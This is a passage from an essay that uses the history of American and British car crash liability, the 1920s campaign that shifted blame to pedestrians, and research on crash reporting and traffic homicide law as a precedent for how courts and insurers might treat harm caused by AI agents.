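# Car crash liability as a precedent for how societies will treat harm caused by AI agents

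## The question and the legal terms it depends on

Car crash liability is the set of legal rules and insurance arrangements that determine who is responsible for deaths and injuries on the road. Nora Freeman Engstrom, a law professor at Stanford, wrote of "some 3.5 million fatalities and counting" in the United States, in an abstract in Legal History Blog's *Engstrom on Cars and Torts* (2018). The yearly counts in the Federal Highway Administration's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026) now add up to more than four million. Yet most of these deaths lead to no homicide charge, and the injured and bereaved usually collect a limited sum from an insurance company. Americans did not always take this for granted. In the early 1920s, many blamed motorists for street deaths and wanted limits on cars.

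AI agents are AI systems that act on the outside world without a person approving each step, and they have begun to cause harm. Courts, insurers and legislatures will have to decide who is responsible for it, and the history of car crash liability is one precedent for how they could do so.

### Road deaths, then and now

The latest full-year figure comes from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) estimates 36,640 deaths, or 1.10 for every 100 million miles driven. The table compares that estimate with earlier years from the FHWA series, including those with the highest death rate per mile (1909), the most deaths (1972) and the lowest death rate per mile (2014).

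| Year | Deaths | Miles driven (billions) | Deaths per 100 million miles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1909 | 1,174 | 2.6 | 45.33 |
| 1921 | 13,253 | 55 | 24.08 |
| 1972 | 55,600 | 1,260 | 4.41 |
| 2014 | 32,744 | 3,026 | 1.08 |
| 2024 | 39,254 | 3,294 | 1.19 |
| 2025 (estimate) | 36,640 | 3,324 | 1.10 |

In 1921 one person died for about every 4 million miles that Americans drove. In 2025 it was one for about every 91 million. But Americans drove sixty times as far in 2024 as in 1921, so the number of deaths tripled while the risk per mile fell by 95%. The fall is continuing. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, from November 2026, estimated 16,750 deaths in the first half of the year and a rate of 1.02. (The fair comparison is with 1.05 for the first half of 2025, since the second half of a year is usually worse.)

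How much safer driving has become depends on the rate used. According to *Fatality Facts 2024* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), deaths per mile have fallen by 64% since 1975 but deaths per person by only 44%, because people now drive more. Similarly, harm per task from AI agents could fall more than harm per person if each task became safer but people used agents for more tasks.

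Safety has improved less for pedestrians than for people in cars. *Should Law Subsidize Driving?* (Shill, 2020), a law review article on the legal privileges of motorists, reported that American pedestrian deaths rose by about half between 2009 and 2018, to 6,283. Deaths then rose further before starting to fall. *Pedestrian Traffic Fatalities by State* (GHSA, 2026), from the association of state highway safety offices, projected 6,732 deaths for 2025, which would be the third yearly fall in a row but still more than in 2018.

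Worldwide, 1.16 million people died on the roads in 2025, according to WHO's *Road deaths fall by 21% globally* (2026). The 21% is the fall in the death rate per head since 2011. iRAP's *WHO new data* reports that the number of deaths fell by 9%. More than half of the dead were walking, cycling or riding a motorcycle.

### How seldom drivers face charges, and how little victims collect

The evidence on charges comes from local counts, mostly of pedestrian deaths. The most useful count is from the San Francisco Bay Area, because it separates drivers at fault from the rest. KALW's *Bay Area drivers face few consequences in pedestrian deaths* (2013) reported the Center for Investigative Reporting's analysis of 434 pedestrian deaths over five years. Investigators had found 238 drivers at fault, and most of them were never charged.

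Counts from other cities are similar, though they include blameless drivers as well as careless ones. In and around Minneapolis and St Paul, 95 pedestrians died between 2010 and 2014 and prosecutors charged 28 drivers, according to the Star Tribune's *In crashes that kill pedestrians, the majority of drivers don't face charges* (2016). WHYY's *Philadelphia drivers rarely prosecuted for crashes that kill pedestrians, cyclists* reported a cycling group's study of 95 crash deaths from 2017 and 2018, which found felony charges against 16% of the drivers. Streetsblog's *What is a life worth in NYC* (2026) followed up all ten New York crashes of January 2025 in which a pedestrian died and police identified the driver, and found that none of the drivers was charged with vehicular or criminally negligent homicide. The New York sample is small, and both the cycling group and Streetsblog campaign for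 safer streets. Still, the four counts agree, and they probably overstate how often road deaths in general lead to charges, since in many other fatal crashes the careless driver is the one who dies.

Almost every state requires drivers to carry insurance for the harm they do to others, but the required amounts are low. Using 2018 figures, Shill found that the most common minimum for one person's bodily injury was $25,000 and the highest was $50,000. The US Department of Transportation values one life saved at $9.6 million when it weighs the cost of a safety measure (the 2016 figure, which Shill uses). The ratio between these amounts overstates the shortfall, because they serve different purposes and some drivers buy more cover than required, but the shortfall is still large for anyone with a serious injury. Victims who go to court win more than half the time and recover about $16,000 on average,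 according to the legal scholar John Goldberg, who reviewed Engstrom's article for the online law journal Jotwell. That average includes many minor injuries, so it is a poor guide to what families receive after a death.

### The legal terms, in one imagined crash

Suppose Ana is driving home on a wet evening at 40 miles an hour, where the limit is 30. She looks down at the radio and hits Ben, who has stepped out between two parked cars without looking. Ben survives with a shattered leg, and his medical bills and lost wages come to $200,000.

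Ben's claim for money falls under *tort law*, the civil law that lets an injured person claim from whoever is responsible for the injury. The usual ground is *negligence*, which means failing to take the care a reasonable person would. Ana was negligent if a reasonable driver would have slowed down in the rain and watched the road. This is a modest standard of fault, and decent people fall short of it every day. Goldberg insists that it is still a standard of fault, and that careless driving that injures someone is a legal wrong against that person even when nobody would call it wicked.

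*Criminal negligence* is a gross departure from reasonable care, bad enough for the state to punish. A prosecutor would probably not charge Ana for glancing at the radio, but might if she had been typing messages at 80 miles an hour. If Ben had died, the charge could have been criminally negligent homicide or vehicular homicide, depending on the state. Because criminal negligence requires a worse failure of care than civil negligence, a driver can be found at fault in a police report and in civil court without facing criminal charges.

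Under *strict liability*, a person must pay for harm they cause whether or not they were careless, so Ana would owe Ben money even if she had kept to the speed limit and watched the road. American courts do not apply this rule to ordinary driving.

*Product liability* is the liability of a maker or seller for harm caused by a defect in a product's design, manufacture or warnings. If Ana had braked in time but her car's badly designed brakes had failed, Ben could have claimed from the carmaker. In practice, a claimant who challenges a design usually has to show that the maker could reasonably have done better, even though lawyers often class product liability as strict. So the Cato Institute's *Should Automakers Be Responsible for Accidents* describes carmakers' liability as based mainly on negligence.

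Ben was careless too. Suppose a jury assigns him a fifth of the fault. Under *contributory negligence*, the older rule, he gets nothing because he was partly at fault. Under *comparative negligence*, his damages fall by a fifth, so Ana owes him $160,000.

Whether Ben gets that money depends on Ana's *liability insurance*, which pays what she owes to others up to a limit. If her policy has the common $25,000 limit, the insurer pays Ben $25,000 and Ana owes the other $135,000 herself. If she has no savings and a small wage, she is *judgment-proof*, which means the court can order her to pay but Ben will not get the money. The threat of such an order therefore gave her little reason to drive carefully. Insurance can weaken that reason as well. Economists call this *moral hazard*, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. Ana might have watched her speed more closely if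 she had expected to pay Ben herself. Shill thinks that insurance probably leads to more driving and more risk, but that requiring it is almost certainly better than not.

Some states use *no-fault insurance* instead. Ben's own insurer would then pay his medical bills up to a limit, without his having to prove that Ana did anything wrong, and in exchange he might lose the right to sue her. Enthusiasm for no-fault peaked in the early 1970s. Goldberg relays Engstrom's account that car insurers stopped opposing comparative negligence to weaken the campaign for no-fault. If she is right, the insurers' tactics helped establish a rule that now determines how much many victims receive.

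### Who stands behind an AI agent

An *AI agent* is an AI system that takes actions with outside effects, such as running code, sending messages or spending money, without a person approving each step. Usually, a *developer* builds the model, a *deployer* puts it into a product or service, and a *user* gives the agent tasks. One company can fill two or all three of these roles.

For example, a shop owner might ask an agent in her bookkeeping software to clear out old files, and the agent might delete a supplier's only copy of a contract. The shop owner is the user, the bookkeeping company is the deployer, and the AI company whose model the software runs on is the developer. In Ana's case, a court can ask what she was looking at in the second before the crash. Nobody was watching the agent when it deleted the contract, because it is designed to work unsupervised. A negligence claim therefore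 has to rest on earlier choices: what the developer tested, what access the deployer gave the agent, and how the owner worded her request. The agent can't pay damages or be imprisoned. The incidents of 2025 and 2026 have already started arguments over which of the three parties should be held responsible.

### Normalization and reasoned acceptance

*Normalization* is the process by which people come to treat a recurring, preventable harm as an ordinary cost that calls for no blame, inquiry or change. Attitudes are hard to measure, so it helps to ask about things that leave a record:

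1. What do people call the harm?
2. Whom do they blame?
3. Does a prosecutor charge anyone?
4. Who pays, and how much of the loss?
5. Does anyone investigate the causes and fix them?

The answers can differ, and for American roads they do. The evidence above on prosecution and payment looks like normalization, but the vocabulary is mixed. GHSA makes drivers the subject of the sentence when it writes that "drivers struck and killed" thousands of pedestrians, while the KALW report criticizes how lightly drivers get off but still refers to "accidents". Blame can also depend on how thoroughly the police investigate. In one Houston case, officers put sole blame on the driver only after video surfaced, according to Axios' *How police investigate pedestrian deaths can make or break a case* (2025).

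The record on causes and repairs is better than the word "normalization" suggests. NHTSA keeps a census of fatal crashes, and cutting the risk per mile by 95% took deliberate effort. But the repairs have been uneven. Shill points out that, as of 2020, American vehicle safety rules covered only the people inside the car being tested, while European rules also covered the pedestrian it might hit. Lawsuits can also expose defects that regulators miss. Goldberg's Jotwell review recounts how the parents of a woman who died in a Chevrolet Cobalt in 2010 sued General Motors and exposed a faulty ignition switch that could disable the brakes and airbags. NHTSA had known of a suspicious pattern of airbag failures in that model but had not acted on it.

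A society can also tolerate a harm for good reasons. *Reasoned acceptance* means that people have compared an activity's benefits with its drawbacks, found the benefits larger, and chosen to live with the remaining risk. The Department of Transportation's figure of $9.6 million for a life is a small example. By that figure, a crash barrier expected to save one life is worth building for $5 million but not for $20 million. Because the figure is explicit, people can dispute it.

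It is less clear that anyone has done this for driving as a whole. *US traffic deaths fall in first half of 2026* (Shepardson, 2026) cites a 2023 NHTSA study that put the yearly cost of crashes at $340 billion, or $1.37 trillion including lost quality of life. Shill grants that driving has large benefits, but he argues that lawmakers and legal scholars have never acknowledged how far the law subsidizes it, let alone tried to justify the subsidy at its present level. He believes the result is more driving than would be best for society. Part of the cost is an *externality*, meaning that it falls on people other than those who carry out the activity. The total benefits of driving can therefore exceed the total costs while pedestrians bear losses for which drivers never pay them. The head of the WHO, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, rejects weighing deaths against benefits at all: "All road deaths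 are preventable and none are acceptable." That is a good goal for engineers, but taken literally it would rule out most motor traffic, and no government acts on it in that sense.

The two kinds of tolerance can look the same to a prosecutor, because Ana goes free under both. Under reasoned acceptance, legislators have considered whether punishing brief inattention makes streets safer and decided that it does not. Ben gets most of his $200,000 from some source, and the city examines why people cross between parked cars on that street. Under normalization, Ben gets $25,000 and drivers continue to travel the same street at 40.

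People may come to tolerate harm by AI agents, with or without good reason, or they may refuse to. The companies behind the agents are few, rich and easy to identify, so people may blame them more than they blamed millions of ordinary drivers. But much of the harm will be lost money and data, which may provoke less blame than deaths and injuries. The questions are whether people will come to tolerate this harm as they did car crashes, whether some of that tolerance would be justified, and which rules on liability, insurance and reporting would compensate victims and get the causes fixed.

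## American streets in the 1920s: how blame moved from drivers to pedestrians

In 1920, it was normal for Americans to walk along a city street, stop in the middle of it to chat, or let their children play there. By 1930, most people accepted that busy streets were for vehicles and that pedestrians who held up traffic anywhere but at a crosswalk were in the wrong. Peter Norton, a historian at the University of Virginia, gives the best-known account of this change in *Fighting Traffic* (Norton, 2008). He argues that Americans had to change their idea of what a street was for before engineers could rebuild cities around the car, and that the car industry and its allies campaigned for that change.

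### The street before the change

Probably well over 210,000 Americans died in traffic from 1920 to 1929, three or four times as many as in the decade before, according to Norton's *Street Rivals* (2007). In cities, about three-quarters of the dead were pedestrians.

Most city people held drivers responsible. Everyone had an equal right to the road by law and custom, provided they did not endanger or obstruct others, and a car was far more dangerous to others than a person on foot. Speed limits reflected the pace of horses, and in 1906 the median state limit in cities was 10 miles an hour. Norton's *When Cities Treated Cars as Dangerous Intruders*, an extract from the book, describes how an Illinois judge in 1921 struck down the city of Joliet's rule that pedestrians must cross at right angles or on crosswalks. It also cites a New York traffic judge who declared in 1923 that nobody had an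 inherent right to drive, because driving was a privilege that the state could withdraw.

Juries took the same side. A safety expert wrote in 1923 that they almost always gave the pedestrian the benefit of the doubt and made the car's owner pay, whoever was responsible. Under contributory negligence, a careless pedestrian should have received nothing, so if the expert was right, juries were ignoring the rule. (He was writing in a car industry journal and urging the industry to act, so he may have exaggerated.)

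Newspapers were often harsher. 99% Invisible's *The Modern Moloch*, a radio episode based on interviews with Norton, takes its title from a 1923 cartoon in a St. Louis newspaper. The cartoon shows a driver kneeling before the grille of a car and offering it a bowl of dead children, much as worshippers of the ancient god Moloch were said to sacrifice children to him. Cities held parades for children who had died in the streets, and bereaved parents dedicated monuments to them.

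But in practice, pedestrians were already giving up the street to drivers. A driver who kept going could force people out of the way, whatever a judge might later decide, and parents were teaching their children to look both ways.

### The Cincinnati vote of 1923

Low speed limits were almost impossible to enforce, so some people wanted *governors*, devices that keep a vehicle below a set speed. When a journal surveyed police chiefs in the mid-1920s, 318 wanted their cities to require governors and 161 did not, although the limit they suggested averaged about 35 miles an hour.

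In 1917, Cincinnati limited cars to 8 miles an hour in the business district and 15 in residential areas, and in return confined pedestrians to sidewalks and crosswalks, according to Cincinnati Magazine's *How Automobiles Chased Cincinnati's Pedestrians Onto the Sidewalks*. Drivers generally ignored the limits. In June 1922, a committee led by a lawyer, Eli Frankenstein, announced that it would collect signatures for an ordinance requiring every car in the city to have a governor limiting it to 25 miles an hour. Its members included a railroad auditor, a letter carrier and the president of a rubber company. All of its money, $1,392.66, came from a manufacturer named Walter Pentlarge. He had hit a four-year-old boy with his car in 1915, and the boy, who was only slightly hurt, was blamed for the collision.

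Norton puts the number of signatures at 42,000, more than a tenth of the population. The opponents raised $7,365.50 from 2,200 donors, some of them large corporations, and bought full-page newspaper advertisements. They warned that the ordinance would cut the city off from visitors, whose cars would have no governors. They also pointed out that a driver could still coast downhill in neutral at any speed. The Chamber of Commerce, the Academy of Medicine and the Central Labor Council joined them. In November 1923 the ordinance lost by 92,427 votes to 14,012.

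The ordinance received only a third as many votes as the petition had signatures. Norton told 99% Invisible that he could not swear the signatures all came from real people, and signing a petition takes little commitment. The opponents outspent the supporters by about five to one, but their budget came to only seven cents per vote cast. That spending is unlikely to explain why 87% voted against the ordinance, especially since doctors and organized labor opposed it along with the car dealers. More likely, many voters wanted safer streets but thought the device was a bad way to get them, so the result is weak evidence of whom they blamed for the deaths. Cincinnati recorded 103 car deaths in the year of the vote and 201 in 1934.

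Norton thinks the petition frightened the industry more than the result reassured it. Carmakers, dealers, automobile clubs and taxi companies had begun to call themselves "motordom". They concluded that defeating one ordinance at a time would not be enough, because people would keep proposing restrictions as long as they believed that cars were intruders in the street.

### How the industry and its allies shifted the blame

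Car interests targeted newspapers early, and local groups already knew how to influence them. The carmaker Roy Chapin recalled that around 1910 all of Chicago's car dealers withdrew their advertising from the Chicago Tribune because it would not mention makes of car, and that the paper soon gave in. The Washington Star often printed articles by the American Automobile Association (AAA) word for word under the names of its own reporters.

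In 1924 the National Automobile Chamber of Commerce, which represented every major carmaker except Ford, set up an accident news service to reach newspapers across the country. Newspapers filled in the Chamber's blank forms with the details of each crash. The Chamber's staff then used the forms to decide who was to blame, and sent the papers statistics and proposals for preventing accidents. George Graham, the car manufacturer behind the plan, had announced that pedestrians were at fault in most accidents before the first form came back.

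By November 1924, Bruce Cobb, the magistrate of New York's traffic court, had noticed that it had become fashionable to blame jaywalking for 70 to 90% of accidents. He suspected that the car industry was behind this but admitted he was not sure. He also saw that such figures were easy to produce because they depended on the statistician's point of view. If a car going 30 miles an hour hit a child who was chasing a ball, one clerk could truthfully record a careless pedestrian and another a speeding driver.

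The word *jaywalking* was older than the campaign. A "jay" was a country bumpkin, so a jaywalker was someone who did not know how to walk in a city. The earliest uses Norton found date from 1909, when *jaywalker* could also mean a person who got in the way of other pedestrians on the sidewalk. When New York's police commissioner applied the word in 1915 to people who crossed in the middle of a block, the New York Times called it "a truly shocking name".

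Safety campaigns spread the new meaning, mostly by embarrassing pedestrians. In Syracuse in 1913, a man in a Santa Claus suit denounced careless pedestrians through a megaphone. In San Francisco in 1920, organizers pulled pedestrians into mock outdoor courtrooms and lectured them in front of a crowd. In Grand Rapids in 1921, Boy Scouts handed out cards that told people they were jaywalking and explained what that meant. At a New York safety parade, a slow-moving Model T repeatedly bumped a clown who played the jaywalker. Automobile clubs and dealers backed many of these events, but they worked with police and local safety councils whose members had their own reasons for wanting fewer deaths.

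The method came from factories. After new workers' compensation laws made employers responsible for injuries at work, industrial safety posters featured a fictional fool called Otto Nobetter, who maimed himself every week. Legal liability therefore does not settle who gets the blame, since a company could be responsible for an injury and still teach people to blame the victim.

Many pedestrians objected. One Michigan couple collected about 15 warning cards by deliberately crossing outside the crosswalks. Critics answered "jaywalker" with "jay driver", and the AAA itself offered a $25 prize for a word for bad motorists. The winner, "flivverboob", came from a slang word for a cheap car and never caught on. Norton says "jay driver" failed too because it had no backer as powerful as motordom and because the insult didn't fit. People could call a driver selfish or cruel, but someone driving a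 fast modern machine did not look like a bumpkin.

The campaign also reached children. By the late 1920s the AAA was the leader in classroom safety teaching, which relied heavily on peer pressure. In 1925, 1,300 Detroit schoolchildren watched the trial of a twelve-year-old accused of jaywalking. A student jury convicted the child and sentenced them to wash blackboards for a week.

In December 1924, Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, convened a national conference on street and highway safety, where industry representatives and public officials worked on uniform traffic laws. The most influential local model was the Los Angeles traffic code, which took effect in January 1925. Its author, Miller McClintock, was a 29-year-old Harvard doctoral student hired by the Los Angeles Traffic Commission. The commission included electric railways, but car interests dominated it, and its president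 was Studebaker's top salesman in the region.

McClintock's code required pedestrians downtown to keep to crosswalks and obey signals. Where there was no signal, they had to raise a hand to stop oncoming cars. Earlier rules in Los Angeles had failed because people ignored them, so E. B. Lefferts of the Automobile Club of Southern California took more care over enforcement. The club persuaded the city to hold off while it explained the rules, and in the week before enforcement began, every radio station in the city broadcast nightly talks about them. Police then mostly blew whistles at offenders instead of arresting them, and passersby laughed as the offenders went back to the curb. Making few arrests also kept most cases out of court, which reduced the risk that a judge would strike the rules down. Officers became stricter after some months, and by the following winter a visiting reporter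 found pedestrians obeying the signals.

The code did give pedestrians the right to stop a car by raising a hand. But the Los Angeles Times reported that nobody used it, because "no pedestrian believed" that the cars would stop.

Car interests then promoted the Los Angeles methods across the country with sponsorship from Hoover's department. In 1928 the national conference issued a Model Municipal Traffic Ordinance with similar rules for other cities to copy.

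The industry supported punishing reckless drivers. In 1924 Graham gave a speech called "Education, Punishment, and Traffic Safety", which a trade journal reprinted under a headline calling for "stern action". This position made commercial sense, because the worst drivers could provoke rules that would restrict all the others. It also attributed the deaths to a few reckless people, which implied that a city should punish them and leave the speed of ordinary cars alone. (Calling an AI agent "rogue" can have a similar effect.) The Cincinnati Enquirer, which earned much of its advertising revenue from car dealers, wrote that the cause of accidents was "men, not machines". Norton points out that pedestrians could be reckless too.

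### How much the industry's campaign explains

Norton summarizes several other historians who give the industry a smaller role. John Rae described a "love affair" between Americans and the car. Scott Bottles, who studied Los Angeles, concluded that the public chose cars over mass transit. Mark Foster and Clay McShane gave much of the credit to city planners, who saw the car as the basis of a better city. Peter Baldwin found that pedestrians in Hartford gave up the streets under pressure from traffic rules and safety measures, which is closer to Norton's view.

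Some of Norton's evidence fits these rival accounts well. Lefferts admitted that pedestrian control was easy to sell to a population that was already "motor-minded". Norton concedes in a footnote that he cannot prove a link between car advertising and editorial policy at the Cincinnati Enquirer or the Los Angeles Times, and that the Los Angeles paper may simply have reflected its readers' sympathies. Police also began to restrict pedestrians well before the industry organized in 1923. New York officers were arresting boys for playing in the street by 1915, and Cincinnati's rules date from 1917. Faster traffic would have driven many people to the sidewalk even without publicity.

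Norton searched five large newspapers and found 119 articles that used any form of "jaywalker" in all the years up to 1922, and 124 in 1924 alone. The Chamber's news service started in 1924 and may have contributed to the increase. But by then Boy Scouts had been handing out cards for years and more people owned cars, and the count can't separate the effects of these causes.

The role of traffic engineers is less clear. Norton argues that most traffic engineering principles of the early 1920s worked against the car industry's interests, because engineers blamed motorists for congestion. By 1930, however, engineers saw their job as keeping cars moving. McClintock's career suggests that the profession and the industry influenced each other, since car interests hired him and his code then became a national model.

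According to 99% Invisible, the idea of a "love affair" with the car reached a wide public through a 1961 television program hosted by Groucho Marx and sponsored by DuPont, which then owned a large share of General Motors. The idea has some support, since millions of people bought cars with their own money. But some of their enthusiasm came after cities had widened streets and built parking lots, which made driving more attractive and walking less so.

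Consumer demand and physical danger probably explain most of why cars took over the roadway, but they explain less well why pedestrians also got the blame for crashes. In 1920, most Americans seem to have wanted cars without believing that a child killed by one had been careless. Norton has strong evidence of a deliberate campaign to shift the blame, though he cannot measure how many minds it changed.

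The word "accident" played a smaller part than its critics might expect. Newspapers were using it long before the campaign, and the New York Times ran an item headed "Street Accidents" in 1915. Cobb used the word too, even though he blamed drivers, while other writers of the time preferred "motor killings". Since the gentler word was already in use, the industry kept it and changed the usual explanation of what caused accidents.

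### Whether the wording of crash news changes blame

Experiments can test whether describing the same crash differently changes what readers think, which historical evidence cannot show. In *Editorial Patterns in Bicyclist and Pedestrian Crash Reporting*, Ralph, Iacobucci and colleagues (2019) first reviewed 200 American local news articles about crashes, half involving pedestrians and half involving cyclists. Reporters repeatedly used sentences like "a pedestrian was hit", which put the victim first and leave out the driver.

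The researchers then showed different versions of one news story to different readers. Hannigan's *Research* (2021), an account from their university, Rutgers, describes the results without giving figures. Readers of the standard version tended to blame the pedestrian, but those whose version used "crash" and made the driver the subject of the sentences were much less likely to do so.

*Language Matters* (von Schneidemesser and Caviola, 2025) repeated the experiment in Germany with 1,537 people, chosen to match the population by age, gender, income and region. Each read one of three versions of an invented story about a driver who killed a pedestrian. The first used the phrasing usual in German newspapers. The second used active verbs, referred to the driver instead of the car, and replaced *Unfall* (accident) with *Kollision*. The third kept those changes and added facts about the street.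 Readers then divided responsibility between the driver, the pedestrian and anything else.

| Readers' answers | Usual wording | Driver named | Driver named, with context |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pedestrian's share of responsibility | 48.9% | 44.4% | 33.2% |
| Driver's share | 43.5% | 48.1% | 54.8% |
| Other causes | 7.5% | 7.5% | 12.0% |
| Readers who wanted no penalty | 22.2% | 18.1% | 11.5% |
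| Readers who would revoke the driver's license | 29.8% | 35.8% | 49.0% |
| Readers who supported a safer street design | 66.9% | 69.9% | 72.6% |

Changes in wording alone shifted about 4.5 percentage points of responsibility from the pedestrian to the driver. The effect is real but modest, and the experiment cannot show which of the changes produced it. Support for a safer street design did not differ by a statistically significant amount.

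The third version had a much larger effect, but it changed more than the language. Its readers learned that the street had no pedestrian crossing, that drivers there often broke the speed limit, and that five pedestrians had already died in the city that year. It also dropped the statement that the driver had "overlooked" the victim. That excuse usually comes from the driver, and police and reporters may have heard no other account. Someone who learns that drivers often speed on a street has a good reason to blame the driver more, so the shift was not just a trick of framing.

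If the German results also apply to the 1920s, the Chamber's statistics probably mattered more than the word "jaywalker". Someone who had read in several newspapers that pedestrians caused most accidents would interpret every ambiguous story with that belief in mind.

Campaigners want writers to replace "accident" with "crash". The Associated Press and the British Medical Journal have both advised against "accident", on the grounds that it makes a preventable event sound like bad luck. Journalists have been slow to change. "Accident" appeared in 47% of the 200 American articles and "crash" in 45%, according to Schmitt (2019), in *Six Ways the Media Is Still Blaming the Victim*. In an earlier German study by von Schneidemesser and other researchers, *Unfall* ("accident") appeared in 80% of articles.

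Nobody has shown that replacing "accident" with "crash" does much on its own. Von Schneidemesser and Caviola note that a 1999 study of the English word by Deborah Girasek found that "accident" may affect people's sense of whether an event was preventable less than the official advice assumes. "Crash" is still the better word for a news report, because it describes what happened and leaves the question of fault open.

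### Motonormativity

The psychologist Ian Walker and two colleagues tried to measure whether people today judge driving more leniently than other risky activities. They call this leniency *motonormativity*. For *Motonormativity* (Walker, Tapp and Davis, 2023), the polling company YouGov questioned 2,157 British adults in October 2016. About half rated five statements about driving, and the rest rated the same statements with a word or two changed so that they were about something else.

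The largest gap was over fumes: 75% of respondents agreed that people should not smoke in crowded areas where others have to breathe the smoke, but 17% agreed when the statement was about driving and car fumes. Respondents were also more willing to accept serious injury as a natural risk of driving than of work. In one pair of statements, they disapproved equally of a delivery driver and a chef who bent safety rules for profit.

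Goddard (2024), in *Windshield Bias, Car Brain, Motornormativity*, asked 403 Americans about nearly the same statements and found a similar pattern. About 94% objected to people smoking near others, while under 20% objected to people driving near others. Three-quarters agreed that anyone who drives has to accept the risk of serious injury, but a third agreed when the statement was about anyone who works.

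Her results are less clear on the statement closest to normalization, that there is no point in expecting people to drive less, so society must accept the consequences. Of the Americans surveyed, 27% agreed, compared with 15% for the same statement about alcohol, but 55% disagreed.

It is also unclear how much of the gap is bias. Driving takes people to work and brings food to shops, and smoking does neither, so someone who had weighed the benefits against the harm could reasonably judge the two differently. That would be reasoned acceptance, although Walker and colleagues call it nonsensical to judge toxic fumes differently according to their source. Their better argument is that people who don't drive gave mostly similar answers to drivers, which suggests something wider than drivers excusing themselves. But non-drivers also benefit from other people's driving, and they were more likely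 than drivers to object to car fumes (31% against 18%).

A later survey tested the idea more severely. *Why do cars get a free ride?* (Walker and te Brömmelstroet, 2025) asked 2,035 people in the Netherlands, Britain and the United States to rate both statements in each of five pairs from 1 to 7. The samples were not representative of the three countries. The gap on fumes was again large, at 2.15 points, but the results for two of the other pairs went against the theory. Respondents were less fatalistic about traffic deaths than about deaths from disease, and less willing to make non-drivers subsidize driving than to make non-cyclists subsidize cycling.

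Answers to the five pairs were also only weakly related to one another. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently a set of questions captures one trait, was 0.28, and researchers usually look for at least 0.7. People may therefore have separate attitudes to fumes, noise, taxes and danger rather than a single pro-car bias. Overall scores were lower in the Netherlands than in Britain or the United States. This fits the idea that surroundings shape these attitudes, but a survey taken at one time cannot show whether the surroundings or the attitudes came first.

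One pair of statements was about whether drivers and operators of dangerous machinery should be responsible for any harm they cause. Respondents agreed slightly less with the statement about drivers, by 0.29 points overall and only 0.16 among Americans. If American drivers who kill seldom face charges, the main reason is probably not a general belief that motorists should escape responsibility.

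## Criminal law: why sober drivers who kill are seldom charged with homicide

Sober drivers who kill are seldom charged with homicide partly because of how legislators and judges have defined the crimes. Early prosecutors could bring manslaughter charges against a driver who killed someone, but they generally had to prove gross or reckless carelessness, and they often lost. Legislators therefore created lesser offences for deaths on the road. New York's highest court then made even the lesser offence hard to prove against a sober driver.

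### Lesser offences for deaths by car

Michigan passed the first American law specifically for deaths by car in 1921, according to *Negligent Homicide or Manslaughter* (Karaba, 1950). Manslaughter there required carelessness so great that it amounted to criminal intent, a Michigan court explained in *People v. Campbell*. The new offence, negligent homicide, covered drivers who killed through speeding or lesser carelessness, and it carried up to five years in prison. It applied even to quite ordinary failures, such as falling asleep at the wheel, for which the state's courts upheld a conviction in 1931. By 1950 about 25 American jurisdictions had special laws for deaths by car.

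Legislators and judges in other states struggled to decide how careless a driver had to be to be convicted. California made ordinary negligence enough in 1935. After the legislature amended the law in 1941, the courts required wilful misconduct, and two years later the legislature repealed the law. Indiana's Supreme Court overturned a man's conviction for reckless homicide because prosecutors had alleged that he was driving at 89 miles an hour and that his brakes were defective, but had proved only the speed. A year later the same court upheld a conviction for manslaughter, the more serious crime, on evidence that the driver had exceeded a limit of 30 miles an hour.

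Lawyers in both America and England blamed juries for the failure of manslaughter charges. Jurors supposedly disliked the word "manslaughter", which suggested brutality, and thought the penalty too heavy for careless driving. Karaba's evidence comes mostly from prosecutors and judges, and prosecutors had an interest in blaming juries. English figures allow a better check. In 1956 Parliament created the offence of causing death by dangerous driving, with a maximum of five years in prison. The transport minister, Ernest Marples, later gave Parliament the figures from before and after the change (Hansard, 1962).

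| Year | Charge | Drivers charged | Convictions | Convictions per 100 charges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1953 | Manslaughter | 62 | 12 | 19 |
| 1954 | Manslaughter | 57 | 13 | 23 |
| 1955 | Manslaughter | 62 | 12 | 19 |
| 1959 | Causing death by dangerous driving | 345 | 228 | 66 |
| 1960 | Causing death by dangerous driving | 405 | 257 | 63 |

The claim about juries is roughly right, though "would not convict" is too strong, since about one manslaughter charge in five succeeded. Jurors don't seem to have thought these drivers innocent. The trade magazine Commercial Motor reported that jurors were quite prepared to convict of plain dangerous driving, and 29 of the 62 manslaughter charges in 1953 ended as that lesser charge. But we can't tell from the figures how much of the later rise came from jurors' feelings about the word "manslaughter", because prosecutors also had to prove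 less for the new offence.

The 1956 offence still left out drivers who were careless but not dangerous. Prosecutors could charge them only with careless driving, the same offence as for a minor collision, and the court did not hear about the death. In 1990 a van driver ran a red light and killed Mansoor Chaudhry, a 26-year-old motorcyclist. The driver got a small fine and three penalty points. Chaudhry's mother founded RoadPeace, a charity for crash victims, which spent the next 15 years campaigning for courts to recognize such deaths. Since August 2008, British prosecutors have been able to charge a driver with causing death by careless driving, which has a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The driving has to fall below the standard expected of a competent and careful driver, rather than *far* below it as the dangerous driving offence requires.

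The change greatly increased convictions. In 1960 there were fewer than four convictions for every hundred road deaths. RoadPeace's *Causing Death by Careless Driving* (2018), which uses official statistics, found that about one in ten fatal collisions in England and Wales led to a conviction for causing a death in 2007, and more than one in four in 2017. Many fatal collisions have no surviving driver at fault, so courts must have convicted a higher share of the at-fault drivers who survived.

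Opponents of the 2008 offence had feared that courts would jail people for a moment's inattention. Most convicted drivers did not go to prison, although the share jailed in England and Wales reached 32% in 2017. Campaigners feared that prosecutors would use the new offence for drivers who deserved the more serious charge of causing death by dangerous driving. This may have happened in Scotland, where prosecutions for the more serious offence fell from 29 in 2007–08 to seven in 2014–15 before rising again. However, these numbers are small, and fatal crashes were also becoming rarer.

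### New York: Boutin and Cabrera

*Tort Concepts in Traffic Crimes* (Kazis 2016), a comment in the Yale Law Journal, examines how New York's courts, police and legislators came to treat traffic deaths more like civil wrongs than crimes.

In New York, a person who causes a death through criminal negligence commits criminally negligent homicide. Criminal negligence means failing to perceive a substantial and unjustifiable risk, when that failure is a gross departure from the care a reasonable person would take. Read literally, this definition could cover a driver who simply wasn't looking.

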